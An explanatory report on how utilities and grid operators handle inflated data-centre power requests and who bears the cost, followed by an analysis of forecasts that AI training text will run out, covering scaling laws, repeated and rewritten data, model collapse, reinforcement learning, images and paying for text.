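By late 2025 some utilities expected to need two or three times as much electricity within a few years, and Levy (2025) reported that regulators were wondering whether to believe them. Many states have since approved special tariffs for large users, with separate prices and contract terms. These may require a customer to pay a deposit or a study fee before the utility will reserve power. They may also require a minimum monthly payment, even if the customer uses no electricity, and an exit fee if the customer leaves early.

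Data-centre developers requested 30 GW from AEP Ohio, whose usual peak demand is 10.5 GW. Ohio's regulators approved a tariff in 2025 that required developers to prove they had the money, pay non-refundable study fees and accept exit fees. The requests fell to 13 GW, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Developers signed new contracts for 5.6 GW, according to RMI, on top of 12.2 GW already under contract. At Indiana Michigan Power, the forecast for 2030 fell by about half after a similar tariff.

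These results strongly suggest that many requests were speculative. But some of the missing demand may have come from real projects that developers moved to states with easier terms.

Grid operators are also changing how they count requests. PJM now counts a project due within three years only if the developer has made a firm commitment, such as signing a contract or starting construction. It discounts later projects that have not reached certain milestones, such as securing a site.

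ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, compared past requests for power with what happened. Large users due to connect between 2022 and 2024 were about 220 days late on average, and data centres drew only about half the power they had requested. In its 2025 forecast, ERCOT therefore assumes that contracted projects will connect 180 days late and that half of the requested power will be needed. For 2030, the forecast includes 37% of the total requested.

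ERCOT's correction improves on taking requests at face value, but it may not suit the newest projects. Most data centres in the sample predate the rush to build for AI. Speculative requests have since multiplied, which would make 50% too high. It would be too low if AI companies use more of the power they request, as they may. The Regulatory Assistance Project's *Building Resilient Foundations for Large Loads* (2026) advises regulators to plan for several scenarios and to make utilities explain their methods.

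### Who pays if the data centres don't come

If a utility builds a power plant for a data centre that never opens, regulators have to divide the cost between the utility's other customers and its shareholders, as they did with the cancelled reactors. A contract with a minimum bill moves the loss to the data centre's owner, but if the owner goes bankrupt, the utility may recover little beyond the deposit.

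Contracts may also end before the utility has recovered the cost of its equipment. Suppose a utility recovers the cost of a plant evenly over 30 years, and a data centre signs a 12-year contract. If the data centre closes when the contract ends and nobody replaces it, the utility's other customers have to pay the remaining 60%. When a technology company builds its own plant instead, the company and its lenders take that risk.

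Other customers can pay a large share of the infrastructure costs even if the data centres open. Feng and You estimated that the growth of data centres on four American grids caused $8.25 billion of these costs in 2025, of which the data centres paid $3.12 billion, or 38%. The burden fell most heavily on rural and lower-income households.

The costs of a wrong forecast can last for decades. In 1983 Washington State's public power agency defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for its unfinished nuclear plants. The bonds lost nearly 90% of their value, and some customers in the region are still paying for reactors that never produced electricity.

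## AI training text: forecasts of running out

AI companies can pay for more chips and power plants, but for training text they depend mostly on what people have already written. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026. A 2024 revision under the same title (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues) moved the date to between 2026 and 2032.

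### Why larger models need more text

Developers measure training text in tokens. A token is about 0.8 English words on average, so a 100,000-word book is about 125,000 tokens. The amount of text per token varies somewhat between models. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a model built partly for Korean, puts the model's training text at 12.5 trillion tokens. Comparable models would split the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens, because some of Motif's tokens cover several words.

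In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text and adjusts its parameters to do better. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives a standard formula for the error that remains:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The other letters are constants researchers fit to experiments, and E is the error no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Enlarging the model shrinks only the middle term, so beyond some point the shortage of text accounts for most of the avoidable error.

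The two exponents are similar, so the best way to use more compute is to increase parameters and text in about the same proportion. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from this result. Since compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the text needed grows with the square root of compute. A run with as much compute as Grok 4's, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, needs about 41 trillion tokens, and one with a hundred times as much needs 410 trillion.

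### From 11 trillion tokens to 300 trillion

In 2022 the researchers counted text that had passed some test of quality, such as peer review or an editor's approval. They estimated 10 to 30 million digital books, up to 170 million scientific papers, and perhaps a few trillion words of public code. Sources like these made up 30 to 50% of good training datasets, so the researchers scaled up the total to allow for news and the better web pages, which gave 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens.

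The largest training dataset at the time had about 2 trillion words, and dataset sizes had been doubling every 15.8 months. At that rate, the largest dataset would reach 9 trillion words after 2.2 doublings, in August 2025. The paper's own central estimate was about a year earlier.

In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, which it had trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than the entire estimated stock of high-quality text. The estimate was too low because the 2022 paper had classed web pages as low-quality text, which it forecast would run out between 2030 and 2050. A 2023 study by Guilherme Penedo and colleagues found that carefully filtered web pages can produce a better model than books and papers. Crookes had made a similar mistake when he ruled out land that farmers later learned to use for wheat.

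According to Villalobos and colleagues, the change in what counted as good text raised their estimate fivefold. The finding that models can learn from the same text several times raised it by a further factor of two to five.

| | 2022 paper | 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Good text | Books, papers, code, news and the better web pages | Well-filtered web pages |
| Allowance for repeats | None | 2 to 5 times |
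| Stock (trillion tokens) | 11 | 300, with a range of 100 to 1,000 |
| Largest dataset (trillion tokens) | 2.5 | 10 to 15 |
| Growth in dataset size | 1.7-fold a year | 2.4-fold a year |
| Text runs out | Before 2026 | 2026 to 2032 |

In the 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues based their new estimate of the stock on the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, which they put at 510 trillion tokens. They assumed that 10 to 40% of it was good enough to use, or 51 to 204 trillion tokens. Using that text two to five times gives between 102 and 1,020 trillion, close to the published range.

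### A crossing date in late 2027

If the largest dataset had 15 trillion tokens in mid-2024 and grew 2.4-fold a year, it would double every 9.5 months. A stock of 300 trillion tokens is 20 times as large, or 4.3 doublings away, so the dataset would match it 41 months later, in late 2027.

The crossing date moves to August 2026 if the stock is only 100 trillion tokens, and to spring 2029 if it is 1,000 trillion. Even the largest stock lasts only until 2029 at this growth rate, so the published range must also allow for slower dataset growth. New writing would delay the crossing date by less than two months if web text grows by 3% a year, the rate given in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025).

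The date also depends on how developers use their compute. They often train a smaller model on more text than the rule of 20 prescribes (overtraining), because a smaller model costs less to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that exceeding the rule by up to 100 times could be profitable, in which case the stock would run out in 2025.

Many recent models are also sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters, the active ones, on each token. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from spring 2025, cites measurements showing that very sparse models do best with about six times as much text per active parameter as ordinary ones. It multiplies this by the roughly 40 tokens per parameter that Meta found best for its own data, which gives about 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, an amount an ordinary model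 would need only with 12 times as much compute.

### How much text models use now

The published figures grew rapidly until spring 2025 and have not grown since. The token counts for Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout come from the forum post, and those for the last three models come from their developers' reports, *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Released | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per active parameter |
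|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 | 210 |
| Qwen 3, largest version | April 2025 | 36 | 1,600 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40, including images and video | 2,400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 32 | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | 670 |

The largest training dataset grew 2.7-fold in the first year, slightly faster than the 2.4-fold a year that the 2024 forecast assumed. If it had grown at the forecast rate from Llama 3 onward, it would have reached 86 trillion tokens by spring 2026, more than two and a half times what DeepSeek used.

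These figures may not represent the leading companies, most of which keep their training data secret. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the training data of Alibaba's 2026 model as undisclosed, although the company had published the total for Qwen 3. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents for 27 releases of models that anyone can download but whose developers share little else about how they were made. Developers gave the size of the dataset for 23 of these releases, but none gave an adequate breakdown by subject. A total of 33 trillion tokens may therefore include repeated or machine-written text.

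A shortage of text probably did not cause the pause. A developer who was short of text would train as large a model as possible on it, but these developers trained fairly small models on hundreds or thousands of tokens per active parameter. The cost of building and running models seems to have limited them more than the supply of text did. Companies have also moved compute to later stages of training. Transformer reports Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than it used for its predecessor.

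### Reading the same text again

Developers can train a model on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, tested this in about 400 training runs, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. The researchers found that repeated text loses value gradually. If U is the amount of different text and r the number of repeats after the first pass, the fresh text that would do the same job is:

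equivalent fresh text = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4))]

| Passes through the text | Equivalent fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 15 | 10.2 × U |
| 40 | 15.2 × U |
| Unlimited | 16.4 × U |

Training a model on the same text four times works nearly as well as training it once on four times as much text, but no amount of repetition works better than having about 16 times as much text. Adding computer code to ordinary text further doubled the supply.

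Most of these experiments used far less text than a leading model does. A reader of the forum post suggested that a dataset of many trillions of tokens already contains many explanations of the same ideas, so training on it again might help less. Another replied that larger datasets still help because they contain more examples of rare things. Neither had evidence from an experiment at that scale.

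The best number of passes also varies with the text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested one to seven passes through high-quality text on several subjects. The best number differed substantially between subjects, and for mathematics it rose with model size. A developer can therefore repeat the most valuable text more often than the rest.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Konwoo Kim and colleagues later studied how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited. They used only 200 million tokens, with much stronger regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so discourages the model from memorising its text. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Ordinary training would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match their best result.

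The gain persisted when the researchers used somewhat more text and when they trained a single model to imitate the group. But Llama 4 Scout's dataset was 200,000 times as large as the main experiment's, and nobody has published a comparable result at that size.

### Rewriting the same text

Developers can also have a model rewrite good text before training on it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K2, had a model rewrite passages in different styles and from different points of view, then checked that the rewrites kept the original meaning. It compared three ways of using the same encyclopedia text to train an early version of K2, and tested each with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

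| Text used | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9% |

All three models were trained on about the same amount of text, so the improvement came from the varied wording. The rewritten versions added no new facts but helped the model learn the existing ones. Moonshot also rewrote mathematical documents as study notes and translated others into English.

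This is good evidence that rewriting works for a model with a trillion parameters, at least when each text is rewritten only a few times. Moonshot rewrote each of its large collections at most twice for the final training run. *Kimi K2* lists factual errors, toxic content and the difficulty of scaling up as unsolved problems.

### Models trained on their own output

Training on machine-written text can also make models worse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used its output to train the next version, and repeated the process. Each generation lost some of the variety in the original text, and the later ones produced repetitive nonsense, a failure known as model collapse.

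When each generation of a model is trained on text written by the previous one, rare subjects disappear first. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a particular village, and each generation is trained on a thousand documents. The chance that none of them mentions the village is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, neither that model nor any later one can write about the village.

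Keeping the original text prevents much of this damage. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed in 10% of the original articles at every generation, the model deteriorated only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in another 2024 paper that developers add machine-written text to what they already have and do not throw the old text away. In a simple mathematical model, they showed that if each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is n times the error after one. If all the data is kept, the multiple is only:

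1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds 1.65, however many generations there are. They also found that keeping the old data prevented collapse in small language models and image generators.

The result is reassuring for developers who have kept text from before chatbots became common, but less so about new web pages, because nobody can reliably tell human writing from machine writing. DeepSeek removes mass-produced and templated pages from its web text to reduce the risk of collapse.

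### Trial and error

For some tasks a model can produce its own training material and a computer can check it. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards:

1. **Attempt.** The model tries the same problem many times, writing out its reasoning.
2. **Check.** A program compares the answer with the correct one, or runs the computer code to see whether it works.
3. **Adjust.** Training makes the kinds of reasoning that succeeded more likely.

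With 100,000 problems, 64 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, one round produces 64 billion tokens, none of them written by people. The developer needs problems and a program to check the answers instead of text.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a post from spring 2025, doubted that the gains from training models by trial and error would extend far beyond competition mathematics and coding. It cited a study that gave models many attempts at each problem. The models trained this way did better when allowed a few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, which suggested that the training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

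That objection is weaker than it sounds, because a user who cannot tell which of 400 answers is right gains little from a model that is right once. Training in the study also lasted only 150 to 450 steps, so the result is weak evidence about much longer training. By 2026 DeepSeek was using reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in fields including mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following, then training a single model to imitate them all. *DeepSeek-V4* places that model three to six months behind the leading closed models in reasoning. The method therefore works at scale and outside competitions, although the ranking does not show how much of the model's ability came from reinforcement learning rather than from the 33 trillion tokens it was trained on.

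### Images and video

The 2022 paper estimated that the internet held between 8 and 23 trillion images. Villalobos and colleagues count each image as about 30 tokens, which gives a total of between 240 and 690 trillion tokens. If every image were as useful as good text, adding them to a stock of 300 trillion tokens would delay the crossing date in the earlier example by only 8 to 16 months.

Video is still accumulating. Several years ago, people were uploading about 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute. At 30 tokens per second of video, that is about 28 trillion tokens a year, nearly as much as DeepSeek's training dataset. However, Villalobos and colleagues assumed only 10 to 50% of the video contained usable images.

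Developers already train models on large numbers of images. To make *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trained K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and visual material. At a later stage of training, text-only examples were enough to bring out the model's ability to reason about images, and worked better than visual examples designed by people. Learning from text therefore carried over to images. But to relieve a shortage of text, learning from images would have to carry over to subjects covered mainly in writing, and there is less evidence for that.

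### Paying for text

Until recently, developers mostly took text from the web without paying for it. In February 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. In May, News Corp, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, signed a five-year agreement with OpenAI reportedly worth more than $250 million. Scarcity may have put a price on text, but the threat of copyright lawsuits probably explains these agreements equally well.

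Training text can be expensive if developers have to pay for all of it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies of about 500,000 books, or $3,000 a book. At 125,000 tokens a book, that is 2.4 cents a token, or $24 billion for a trillion tokens. The settlement is a poor guide to normal prices, because it compensated authors for piracy and the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal.

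Paying people to write a trillion tokens of new text would cost $16 billion, assuming a writer produces 1,000 words an hour for $20. It would take 800 million hours, or a year's work for 400,000 full-time writers. Paying makes more sense for small amounts of expert work than for replacing the web as a source of text.

Villalobos and colleagues observed in 2024 that leading AI companies spent far more on compute than on data, and expected them to spend more on data than on compute if data became the main limit. Known licence fees for training text are still tiny compared with the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter of 2026. This suggests that ordinary text is not yet the main limit, though it could also mean that little useful text is for sale.

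Private communications are a much larger potential source. The 2022 paper estimated that recording everyone's texts, phone calls and video meetings might yield 10,000 trillion words. The revised paper describes large-scale use of this material as unlikely, because of legal obstacles and because competing companies hold it.

### Languages, expert work and robots

A large total supply of text does not help much with subjects people have written little about. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) says data is especially scarce for languages other than English, high-quality code, mathematics and medicine. If a language has only a billion tokens online, training on them repeatedly is worth at most about 16 billion tokens of new text by Muennighoff's formula, or 0.05% of what DeepSeek used. Models can apply much of what they learn in English to other languages, but this does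 not cover idioms or local knowledge that nobody has written down in English.

Records of expert work are scarce for a different reason: people publish their results more often than the steps that led to them. Moonshot found few natural examples of people planning long tasks and carrying them out with tools, so it built simulated tools and tasks and kept the attempts that passed its checks. This method works best where a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. That is harder in medicine, where a treatment may take months to show its effect, and in law, where experienced lawyers can disagree about whether a contract is well drafted.

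Training robots requires records of movement and force, which neither text nor ordinary video contains. Someone usually has to operate a robot to collect these records. At the rate used for video, 30 tokens a second, a thousand robots recording day and night for a year would produce a little under one trillion tokens.
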